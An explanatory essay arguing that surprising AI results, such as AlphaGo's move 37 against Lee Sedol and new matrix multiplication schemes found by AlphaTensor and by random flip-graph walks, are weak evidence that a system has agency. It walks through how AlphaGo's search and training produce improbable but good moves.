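# Why surprising AI outputs are weak evidence of agency

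## Move 37 and the step from surprise to agency

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes produce results that no person had thought of, such as an unfamiliar move in a board game or a quicker way to multiply matrices. Observers often read such a result as a sign that the system has its own goals and plans and could pursue them outside the task its designers gave it. The best-known example is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go against the South Korean professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. Many Go players and AI researchers now use the name for any effective idea from a machine that people would not have had.

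A surprising result is weak evidence of agency because search under a fixed objective can produce results that astonish experts, whether or not the system could plan in an open world. Agency is goal-directed action that would adapt if the actions had different effects. It comes in degrees and is always relative to some domain. In open-world planning, the system must find the relevant objects, actions, rules or intermediate goals for itself. Search means generating many candidates and keeping those that score best on some objective. A fixed objective is a measure of success, such as winning the game, that the designers set and the system cannot change.

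### The second game in Seoul

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo and entered it in a five-game match against Lee, the winner of 18 world titles. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a day-by-day log of the match, lists the terms as even games, two hours of thinking time per side and a prize of one million dollars. Lee had predicted that he would win by a landslide. AlphaGo won four games to one.

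In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround territory and the other's stones. *Go wins for Google AI program* (Banks, 2016) puts the usual choice at about 200 moves a turn. Players count lines from the edge and learn early that a stone on the third or fourth line best balances secure territory at the side against influence over the centre. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. By convention, players make this move on the third or fourth line, because pressing from closer to the centre lets the opponent take too much territory along the edge.

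On 10 March AlphaGo, playing black, made a shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a white stone on the fourth. Lee had left the room to smoke. The documentary *AlphaGo* (2017) records what people said about the move. One person thought it was a mistake, and another was sure it was bad but could not say why. A commentator on the English broadcast said the stone was a little high, then admitted to not knowing whether the move was good or bad. Some players suspected that the operator, a DeepMind engineer who placed the program's stones, had put this one on the wrong point. When Lee came back, he thought for more than 12 minutes, where one or two would have been normal. He resigned after 211 moves.

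Accounts of move 37 usually include DeepMind's estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it, which Google published in a post at the end of the match. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, explains in the documentary that he looked inside the program for this number after the commentators had said, almost unanimously, that no human would choose the move. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, traces it to AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind had trained this network to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server, so the figure is a model's estimate of how often a strong player would pick that point in that position. Silver was referring to this network when he said that AlphaGo "went beyond its human guide" (quoted in IT Brew's *where does alphago go now*, 2025).

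The number is less extreme than it sounds. With 36 stones played, about 325 points were still open, and strong players would seriously consider only a handful of them. Those few get nearly all the probability, leaving very little for each of the others, most of which are poor moves. It is therefore easy to find an improbable move on a Go board, but much harder to find one that is also good.

Commentators disagree about how much move 37 decided the game. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, calls the move "decisive" in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) and writes that a hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional who reviewed the game at the time, admired the shoulder hit but called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame. Analysis by later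 engines, which play better than AlphaGo did in 2016, supports a view between these two. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that one of them, KataGo, would have made another exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's estimate of who is winning also changes little across the move and the replies to it. Move 37 was most likely a very good move in a position that offered other good ones.

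### What players and developers made of it

People quote Lee's reaction more than any other. In a statement on Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo*, he says he had thought of the program as a calculator of probabilities and "merely a machine", but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Lee (2024) supports this judgement in *8 years later* by arguing that Go has so many possible board configurations, about 10^170, that a program "has to be creative, not just calculative". This argument is not strong, because a program that can't check every position can still rely on calculation by checking a well-chosen few.

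Lee, too, credited AlphaGo with creativity but nothing more. Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports a 2024 interview in which he said that AlphaGo had none of the rhythm players feel in a game between people. By the tenth anniversary of the match, he was describing AI as a very powerful tool. *Lee Sedol: AlphaGo Was a Guide to the Future* (Min, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, says he believes that only people can set the overall standards, choose the direction and make value judgements. *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (Jo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he added conviction, philosophy and narrative to this list. So Lee, the most famous witness to AlphaGo's creativity, does not believe that such systems choose their own goals.

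*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, reprints a 2020 interview in which Silver, too, speaks of creativity. He calls move 37 a clear instance in which "computers exhibited creativity" and attributes that creativity to self-play, the stage of training in which a program plays against versions of itself. In his account, self-play keeps trying variations and retains what works, and millions of "micro discoveries" accumulate until some lie outside human knowledge.

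Silver's best illustration is AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games. Over 40 days of training, it found the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for sequences no human knew. Silver, who admires Move 37, concludes that such discoveries "should come as no surprise" if the process runs for long enough. If the training method makes new ideas likely, then a new idea is mostly evidence that the method works, and little evidence of any purpose beyond winning.

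Even people who knew how the program worked talked about its plans. Marc Lanctot, who helped to build AlphaGo and watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing "what AlphaGo's plan was or could be". People easily talk this way about anything that behaves purposefully. A DeepMind engineer in the documentary had noticed commentators calling AlphaGo "he" and "she", apparently without realizing it, and found this odd because to its makers AlphaGo was "a very, very simple program".

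Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, basically agrees with the engineer. Go has exact rules and a single reward at the end, win or lose, and DeepMind combined existing methods at a very large scale with much careful engineering. That describes the design, but the trained networks contain a great many learned numbers, and nobody can tell from the design what those numbers represent. The engineer's remark is a good reason to doubt that AlphaGo had a hidden inner life, though it does little to show that the system's internal workings are uninteresting.

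Hassabis's anniversary essay makes the boldest connection between the move and general AI. It says the move showed "incredible foresight", and that the creative spark first seen there set off breakthroughs that now lead towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The connection is one of methods, since Hassabis expects AGI to need AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, specialised tools, and the world models (internal representations that predict what follows from actions) of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI. All of that could be true even if move 37 revealed nothing about AlphaGo's own agency.

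The essay is quite restrained about the 2016 system. Hassabis writes that true original invention "will require something more", and gives the example of an AI that could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. Google was more cautious still in its 2016 post, and said that a machine with flexible, general abilities remained a long way off.

### The argument from surprise

None of these people argues all the way from a surprising move to an agent at large in the world. The parts of that argument circulate separately, in words like "creative", "foresight" and "plan", and it is left to the audience to put them together. Written out, it has four premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

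1. The output is new and effective.
2. No human would have produced it.
3. New and effective outputs come from strategic thinking.
4. So the system is an agent that could plan in the wider world.

Premise 1 requires an output to be both original and effective. In a text for Google Arts & Culture's 2019 exhibition *The story of AlphaGo*, Hassabis explained that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, so a move counts as creative only if it is also effective. Move 37 meets this standard, though perhaps less impressively than its reputation suggests. The section on matrix multiplication tests the premise more reliably, because anyone can check an algorithm and count its steps.

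The word "no" makes premise 2 too strong. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, says in the same exhibition text that no experienced human would ever have played move 37, but then cites the 1 in 10,000 estimate, which is small but not zero. Three days after game 2, Lee won game 4 with move 78, to which DeepMind gave the same odds. People already knew that Lee was an agent, and the odds of his move had no bearing on that. The section on what novelty measures covers premise 2 in detail, including how much a new result should raise confidence that a system is an agent.

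Premise 4 contains two steps that are easy to mistake for one, from strong play to agency within Go, and from agency within Go to planning in the outside world. AlphaGo dealt only with a board of 361 points, and its designers supplied the rules and the goal. Even if it was an agent on that board, that doesn't show it could have coped anywhere else. The section on definitions separates the two steps, and the one on psychology examines why people take both without noticing. Two further sections test the premise against better evidence, first from how a system behaves when its circumstances change and then from what researchers find inside it. The mathematical discoveries of general-purpose models test the whole argument, because those models are not confined to a single game.

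A novel result is not evidence against agency, because a system that could plan in an open world would presumably surprise people too, perhaps often. Learning that the result came from search is not evidence against agency either, because an agent may well plan by searching. Someone who learns how AlphaGo works and concludes that every surprising system must be a mere calculator makes the same mistake in the other direction. The output alone is weak evidence, but other facts about the same system may be much stronger evidence.

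The argument depends mostly on premise 3, the claim that new and effective outputs come from strategic thinking. Random search for matrix multiplication algorithms is particularly hard to reconcile with this premise. The premise can be checked fairly directly for move 37, because DeepMind published how AlphaGo chose its moves.

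## How AlphaGo's search found move 37

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), published six weeks before the match in Seoul, explains how AlphaGo picks a move. It describes the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. According to a later paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.), the version that faced Lee was similar in most respects, but it had larger networks and DeepMind trained it for longer. The constants below are from the Fan Hui match, and DeepMind may have changed some of them for Seoul.

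### Learning from human games and from results

Silver, Huang and colleagues estimate that a game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each. That makes roughly 250^150 possible games, far too many to check. To reduce the search, AlphaGo spends most of its effort on moves to which its policy network assigns high probability. It also stops searching well before the end of the game and uses a second network, the value network, to estimate the result.

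DeepMind first trained the policy network on positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs. The network received the board as a 19-by-19 image, and training adjusted its weights to make the human's move more probable. On positions not used in training, the network's most probable move matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. This stage of training did not reward winning, so a network that copied a common human mistake would still score well.

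DeepMind then trained a copy of the policy network through self-play, having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The network was scored only at the end of each game, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made the moves from won games more probable and the moves from lost games less probable. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the new network beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

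The value network learned from the results of such games. It predicts who will win from a given position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same winner. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each. The network's error on unfamiliar positions fell from 0.37 to 0.234, almost as low as its error on the training positions.

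AlphaGo's self-play policy network was a stronger player than the original network, which was trained to imitate people, but the search worked better with the original network's probabilities. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one. Self-play influenced the search through the value network instead. AlphaGo therefore drew on human play to suggest moves, but much of its evaluation of them came from games that no human had played. This matters for move 37 because a move that people would very rarely play, but that the value network rates highly, will almost by definition surprise people if AlphaGo plays it.

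### The four stages of the search

During a game, AlphaGo combines the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations and spends more effort on those that look promising. The tree starts from the current position and branches with each possible move. Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, has four stages.

1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the reply with the highest score for the other side, and so on until it reaches the edge of the tree.
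2. Expand. Once more than about 40 simulations have taken a move that leads out of the tree, the program adds the resulting position to the tree, and the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves available there.
3. Evaluate. The value network estimates who will win from the position at the edge. Separately, a much faster and cruder policy plays both sides to the end of the game. This quick playout is a rollout, and it gives a plain win or loss.
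4. Back up. The program adds the evaluation to the record of every move on the path, which changes their average values and raises their visit counts by one.

The score in the first stage is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move a, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of visits it has had, and N is the number of visits to all moves in that position together. The constant c sets how much the program explores, and DeepMind put it at 5. The part after the plus sign is a bonus. It favours moves that the policy network finds probable, shrinks as a move collects visits, and grows slowly for a move the search keeps passing over.

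The evaluation in the third stage is

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of the rollout, +1 or −1. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, so the two count equally. Rollouts are crude, since the fast policy matches the human move in only about 24% of positions, but it needs two millionths of a second per move where the full network needs three thousandths. DeepMind also tried the search with the value network alone and with rollouts alone. The even mixture won at least 95% of its games against the other variants.

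When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest average value, because a move simulated only three times can have a high average by luck. If the most visited move and the highest-valued move differ, the program searches for longer.

Search makes AlphaGo much stronger. On one machine, with about five seconds per move, the full program had a rating of 2,890, while the policy network playing its most probable moves without any search had a rating of 1,517. With that gap, the full program should win more than 999 of every 1,000 games against the policy network alone.

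### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers for a position with only two moves worth considering, A and B. The policy network gives A a prior (its probability before any search) of 0.3 and B a prior of 0.0001. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.10, which means a 55% chance of winning, and every simulation through B would return 0.20, which means a 60% chance. An untried move has an average value of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero, and c is 5.

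| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.249 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.115 | 0.050 |
| 45,804 | 45,804 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 45,805 | 45,804 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.254 |
| 91,609 | 45,804 | 45,805 | 0.110 | 0.200 |

B gets no simulations for a long time. Its bonus, 0.0005 × √N, grows very slowly, while A's bonus, about 1.5 / √N, shrinks. B's score passes A's only after 45,804 simulations. The first visit to B then returns a value of 0.20, which raises its score far above A's, and every further simulation goes to B. After 91,609 simulations B has one more visit than A, so AlphaGo would play B if the search ended there.

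B's advantage doesn't need to be large. With a value of 0.11 instead of 0.20, B would take the lead after exactly the same number of simulations. But most improbable moves are bad, and the search drops them quickly. If B's first visit had returned −0.30, the search wouldn't have visited it again until about 2.6 million simulations had passed. Luck also matters. A value network estimate of 0.20 combined with a lost rollout gives −0.40, so a good move can look terrible on its first visit and then go unvisited for millions of simulations.

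In practice, AlphaGo usually reached such moves sooner. DeepMind flattened the priors by raising them to the power 0.67 and rescaling them, which cut the ratio between A and B from 3,000:1 to about 214:1. In an even position, where A is also worth 0, B would get its first visit after about 3,000 simulations even without the flattening. The version that played Fan Hui could use 1,202 processors, and one processor thread could run about 1,000 rollouts a second from an empty board, so a search of 90,000 simulations probably took seconds.

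Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, similarly argues that the real move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome its low prior. The example suggests that a move's value only has to be higher than those of the other moves, provided the search is long enough. This also fits the later finding that KataGo's estimate of who was winning hardly changed across the move. Bailey's doubt that the move was inevitable is better supported. Rollouts are random, self-play might never have explored similar positions, and the search might have run out of time before trying the move. The formula guarantees that an untried move's bonus keeps growing, but only while the program keeps searching.

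In the formula, the 1 in 10,000 is P(a), the prior from which the search begins. AlphaGo's rule was to play the move with the most visits at the end of the search, which was move 37. People who quote 1 in 10,000 as the chance that AlphaGo would play the move are therefore confusing the prior with the result of the search. The actual chance in that position was far higher and may have been close to 100%.

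### What DeepMind supplied

None of the four stages requires the program to work out what game it is playing. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list everything that AlphaGo Zero, the most self-sufficient of these programs, received from its designers. The designers gave it the complete rules, which it used to compute the position after any sequence of moves. They also gave it the legal moves in every position, a scoring method to decide who had won, and a rule that the game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves. They matched the shape of its network to the 19-by-19 grid and built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a position means.

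The 2016 program's inputs also included hand-made features, such as how many stones a move would capture and whether a ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board, would succeed. DeepMind programmed it to resign when its best move had less than an estimated 10% chance of winning.

All of this makes the search much easier than most planning outside games. AlphaGo could try a line of play a hundred thousand times without consequences, and the simulated board always behaved exactly like the real one. It never had to work out whether some unlisted action was possible or whether winning was the right goal. It did look ahead, and did so fairly well. In one informal game, Fan Hui answered one of AlphaGo's moves, then said in a later commentary that the reply AlphaGo had predicted was better. Whether such planning inside a game counts as agency depends on definitions that a later section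 gives.

### Game 4 and the moves that went wrong

Many of AlphaGo's other surprising moves were not good, which one might not expect if a strategic mind had produced move 37. In game 4, AlphaGo was doing well until Lee, playing white, placed move 78 in the centre of the board, and its estimate of its position was then badly wrong for eight moves. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79 but "thought" it was doing well until move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes his correction that he meant only the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87".

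The search explains part of this. The policy network had given Lee's move odds of 1 in 10,000, so when AlphaGo considered its own earlier moves, it would have spent few or no simulations on that reply. Older chess programs try every move as far ahead as they can look, because a move that seems harmless may start a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search samples moves instead, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes it as deliberately missing some. After the opponent moves, AlphaGo keeps only the part of its search tree below that move, so if it had hardly visited that branch, it had almost nothing to keep.

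That can't be the whole explanation, since AlphaGo could then search from the real position and still went wrong. Silver, quoted by the news site beSUCCESS, said that a program which learns from self-play has "holes in its knowledge", and that it is hard to say where they are. A program that mostly plays against itself seldom meets opponents who would expose them. Researchers later found such holes in much stronger Go programs too, as the section on behaviour describes.

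Move 78, the best-known human move of the match, may not have been sound. Michael Redmond, the 9-dan professional who commented on the match in English, called it "really brilliant" after the game. Garlock reported in the *American Go E-Journal* that Redmond concluded, after studying the position further, that the move did not work. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) supports him, showing that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. The move succeeded because it led AlphaGo into a weakness, and a better program would probably have refuted it.

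AlphaGo then played several moves that made no sense to anyone. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* picks out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost AlphaGo points or later opportunities. The selection rule offers a plausible explanation, though not an established one. When every move probably loses, the average values lie close together, and a threat that wins if unanswered can come out slightly ahead because the crude fast policy used in rollouts sometimes fails to answer it, even though Lee never would. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* quotes Hassabis as saying after the game that DeepMind was not yet sure what had happened. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

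In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's own commentary, Fan Hui describes how AlphaGo played move 58 of game 5 and let a whole group of its stones die. The move looked foolish to people, who wondered whether the program had blundered again, but Fan looked at the data and found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed. Ten moves later the estimate was above 70%, partly because the dead stones had made another sequence possible at the bottom of the board. Fan also calls move 40 of the same game outstanding and says it surpassed the imagination of the people watching. In one game, the same procedure produced both an unexpected move that observers admired and another that looked like a disaster.

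Other odd moves arise because AlphaGo, as Kierulf points out, maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. Suppose one move has a 90% chance of winning by 20 points, and another has a 92% chance of winning by half a point. A human player might well prefer the first, since a big lead leaves room for later mistakes, but AlphaGo tends to choose the second. Late in a won game, many moves have practically the same chance of winning, so their average values hardly differ and the choice between them depends largely on the priors and random rollouts. AlphaGo may then give away a few points for no reason. Fan saw something similar in game 5, where AlphaGo did not try to protect its large area in the centre when it estimated its chance of winning at about 85%. A spectator could mistake the effects of this objective for carelessness or even generosity.

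### AlphaGo Zero and the corner patterns

A single search explains how AlphaGo could choose an improbable move, but not how its value network learned to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero is the best example of how that ability develops, because it began with random play and DeepMind recorded its play during training.

In each position of its practice games, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations. DeepMind then trained the program's single network, which served as both policy and value network, to predict the moves the search had favoured and the winner of the game. The search usually chose stronger moves than the network alone. Training on those moves therefore improved the network, which gave the next search better suggestions to start from. A new version replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games.

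A 55% winning rate amounts to a lead of only about 35 rating points. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. About 41 steps of the minimum size would cover that gap. DeepMind (2017) also describes each round as improving the system by a small amount. Ratings don't add up this neatly in practice, but the arithmetic shows how a long series of small gains can lead to play far beyond human level.

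DeepMind also designed the program to try odd moves. In practice games, random noise made up a quarter of the prior for each move in the current position, so the search had some chance of trying any legal move and could still reject the bad ones.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues recorded when each of five human joseki (corner sequences) first appeared during a three-day training run, and which corner sequences the program played most often at each stage. After three hours it chased captures greedily, like a human beginner. At ten hours its most frequent corner move was weak. At 47 hours it most often played a corner invasion that is also common among professionals, and later it played a previously unknown variation of that invasion more often.

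AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in its training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. AlphaGo Zero was beating that network within the first day of training, even though the network was better at predicting professionals' moves.

The training record shows that AlphaGo Zero replaced weak corner sequences, or joseki, with ones humans play, and then replaced those with slightly better ones. Someone who saw only the finished program would find joseki with no history in human Go, and might well imagine that a flash of inspiration produced them. The new joseki no longer seem strange. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Silver says that professionals now study them and that they have become normal in top-level play.

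## New matrix multiplication algorithms from a trained player and from a random walk

A new algorithm for multiplying matrices is easier to judge than move 37. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program descended from AlphaGo. For several matrix sizes, AlphaTensor found algorithms that use fewer multiplications than any known before. Later that year, Kauers and Moosbauer matched or beat nearly all of these results in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022), using a program that makes random changes to a known algorithm. Matrix multiplication is therefore a good test of premise 3, the claim that new and effective outputs come from strategic thinking.

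### Why fewer terms mean fewer multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To find one entry of the product of two matrices, the textbook method multiplies each number in a row of the first by the matching number in a column of the second and adds the results. For 2×2 matrices with entries a11, a12 and so on in the first, b11, b12 and so on in the second, and c11, c12 and so on in the product, c21 = a21·b11 + a22·b21. The product has four entries and each takes two multiplications, so the method uses eight.

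In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The method multiplies sums of entries and uses most of the results more than once. Two of the seven products are

m2 = (a21 + a22)·b11

m4 = a22·(b21 − b11)

Adding m2 and m4 gives a21·b11 + a22·b21, which is c21. This alone saves no multiplications, but m4 is also used to compute c11, and m2 is used to compute c22.

Strassen's method needs extra additions, which matter little for large matrices. The entries can themselves be blocks of numbers, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the textbook method's 64.

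Fawzi and colleagues describe the search for such methods in terms of a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. The tensor for 2×2 matrices has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the product. A cell contains 1 if the two matrix entries are multiplied together and the result is added to that entry of the product, and 0 if not. Eight cells contain a 1. The tensor is the same whatever numbers are in the matrices.

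Each multiplication in an algorithm corresponds to a simple array called a rank-one term. For m2 the term is

(a21 + a22) ⊗ b11 ⊗ (c21 − c22)

The first two parts give the sums to multiply, and the third means that the algorithm adds the product to c21 and subtracts it from c22. Multiplying out the brackets shows which cells the term fills. The a22·b11 in c21 does not belong there, but the term for m4 cancels it. An algorithm is correct exactly when its terms add up to the fixed tensor.

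A sum of R terms therefore gives an algorithm with R multiplications. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) explains that any algorithm of this standard (bilinear) form with R multiplications also gives a sum of R terms. Researchers call such a list of terms a scheme. The smallest possible number of terms is the tensor rank, which is 7 for 2×2 matrices. The rank for 3×3 matrices is unknown, and the best known scheme, which Julian Laderman published in 1976, has 23 terms.

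### AlphaTensor's single-player game

Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for a scheme into a single-player game, TensorGame. The game starts with the full multiplication tensor. On each move, the player picks a rank-one term with coefficients from a small set, such as the integers from −2 to 2, and the game subtracts it from the tensor. The player wins when every cell is 0, because the chosen terms then add up to the original tensor.

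Every move has a reward of −1, so Strassen's scheme scores −7 and the textbook scheme −8. If the player reaches the move limit before every cell is 0, it also receives a penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of terms the remaining tensor would need. The scheme with the fewest multiplications therefore gets the best possible score.

For most matrix sizes of interest, the player has more than a trillion possible moves at each step, far more than in Go. DeepMind based AlphaTensor on AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. Like those programs, AlphaTensor combines a neural network with tree search, but it can't list every move, so the search considers only a sample of moves that the network generates.

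DeepMind also found an easy way to generate training examples. Splitting a tensor into few terms is hard, but adding up random terms is simple and produces a tensor with a known solution. AlphaTensor learned partly by imitating these solutions and partly from its own games. Training on both worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random tensors do not much resemble the multiplication tensor.

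AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's and Laderman's schemes and improved on the best known results for several other sizes. For 4×4 matrices, it found a scheme with 47 multiplications, where Strassen's method needs 49. This scheme works only modulo 2, an arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. It also reduced the count for 5×5 matrices from 98 to 96, again modulo 2. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

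It also found more than 14,000 schemes for multiplying 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic with 49 multiplications. None of them can be turned into another by a symmetry, such as reordering the factors. The only scheme with 49 known before this was Strassen's method applied twice, so the new schemes save no multiplications. New schemes are evidently common, much as improbable moves are common on a Go board, and the hard part is finding one that uses fewer multiplications.

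### One flip and one reduction by hand

Kauers and Moosbauer's program starts from a scheme that is already correct, such as the textbook one, and changes it in two ways. A flip replaces two terms that share a factor with two other terms that have the same sum:

u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w)

A reduction merges terms to make the scheme one term shorter. This is possible when some terms share a factor and, in another position, one term's factor can be written as a sum of multiples of the other terms' factors.

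The table shows how a flip and then a reduction change three products. These products are an invented fragment of a larger scheme, whose other products would cancel any terms that don't belong in the final result.

| Stage | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a11·b11, added to c11 | a11·b12, added to c12 | a21·(b11 + b12), added to c11 |
| After the flip | a11·(b11 + b12), added to c11 | a11·b12, added to c12 and subtracted from c11 | a21·(b11 + b12), added to c11 |
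| After the reduction | (a11 + a21)·(b11 + b12), added to c11 | a11·b12, added to c12 and subtracted from c11 | – |

No reduction is possible at first. The flip uses the factor a11, which products 1 and 2 share, and leaves the number of multiplications at three. After it, products 1 and 3 have the same second factor and the same destination, so they merge into one. With a11 = 2, a21 = 3, b11 = 5 and b12 = 7, every row of the table gives 46 for c11 and 14 for c12.

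The flip was useful only because of what it made possible. A person might well choose it for that reason, but the program has no such reason. It checks whether the current scheme, or any scheme one flip away, allows a reduction, and makes the reduction if so. Otherwise it makes a random flip and checks again. It has no way to assess whether a flip leads towards a short scheme or away from one, and depends on making a great many flips. Kauers and Moosbauer's implementation makes a hundred million flips within minutes and uses almost no memory.

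For 2×2 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer mapped all 272 schemes that such steps can reach from the textbook one, working modulo 2 and counting schemes that differ only by a symmetry as one. Strassen's scheme is eight steps from the textbook one. For 3×3 matrices, they found nearly 600,000 schemes exactly four steps from the textbook one or its equivalents, and none of them allows a reduction. Yet more than 95% of walks with ten million steps reached a scheme with 23 multiplications, the same number as Laderman's.

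### The objection about the starting point

Kauers and Moosbauer's best-known result is a 5×5 scheme with 95 multiplications modulo 2, one fewer than AlphaTensor's. Their random walk found it in seconds, but it started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme. When it started from the textbook scheme, it got down only to 97. A fair objection is that the random walk only improved a scheme that a trained player had discovered.

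The objection doesn't apply to the other sizes. Starting from the textbook scheme, the program also found 4×4 schemes with 47 multiplications, matching AlphaTensor's most famous result. For a 4×4 matrix times a 4×5 matrix, it found a scheme with 60 multiplications, compared with AlphaTensor's 63. Kauers and Moosbauer had a reason to look for 47 because AlphaTensor's results had shown it was possible, but the walk didn't use this knowledge, except perhaps to determine when to stop.

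*Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) answered the objection for 5×5 matrices as well. It changed the method in two ways. If the walk goes too long without a reduction, the program adds one multiplication to the scheme, which can free it from a dead end. The program also begins with a 2×2 part of the problem and extends that part step by step until it covers the full matrices. Starting from the textbook scheme, the program reached 94 multiplications on a single thread of an ordinary processor. According to Arai and colleagues, AlphaTensor had used a 64-core TPU, Google's specialised AI hardware.

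| Matrices (modulo 2) | Best before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Flip graph, from textbook scheme | Adaptive flip graph, from textbook scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 64 | 63 | 60 | 60 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 80 | 76 | 76 | 73 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 94 |

People came up with the order in which the program extends the problem. Without it, a hundred million steps did not remove even one of the 125 multiplications in the textbook 5×5 scheme. People also designed TensorGame, its rewards and the practice tensors. In both cases, they chose the search space and the measure of success, and then a program searched.

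### What the random walk does without

The random walk produced new, correct algorithms that used fewer multiplications than any mathematicians had found in half a century, though it keeps only one correct scheme in memory at a time. It has no representation of a goal, since the preference for fewer multiplications exists only in the designers' rule for accepting reductions. It does not look ahead beyond the schemes one flip away. It has no model of the world and no information about what matrices are for.

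Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim. AlphaTensor did look ahead inside its game, and the flip graph gives no reason to doubt that. But someone given a 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications, and not told where it came from, could not infer from its novelty that a planner had produced it.

The comparison depends on features of the problem that suit a random walk. Every flip turns a correct scheme into another correct scheme, so no step introduces an error. The measure of success is exact and takes almost no time to compute. A random walk would do badly at Go, where most random changes to a good move produce a bad one and the result comes a hundred moves later. Novel output is therefore weakest as evidence of planning when small changes keep a solution correct and results are quick to check. Many of the problems on which AI systems have surprised people are like this.

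### A quantum experiment thought to be impossible

In 2014, several years before AlphaTensor, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design quantum optics experiments. He describes it in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. The program could simulate every device in Krenn's laboratory, including lasers and beam splitters. It combined devices at random, computed the resulting state of the light, and reported any set-up in which all the photons (particles of light) were maximally entangled. When a set-up produced interesting entanglement, the program added it to its toolbox as a ready-made part.

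Entangled photons have linked properties. In Krenn's illustration, a pair might be both red, both green or both blue, which counts as three-dimensional entanglement. The program had two crystals, each able to produce such a pair. Krenn assumed the two pairs together could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found a design with 10.

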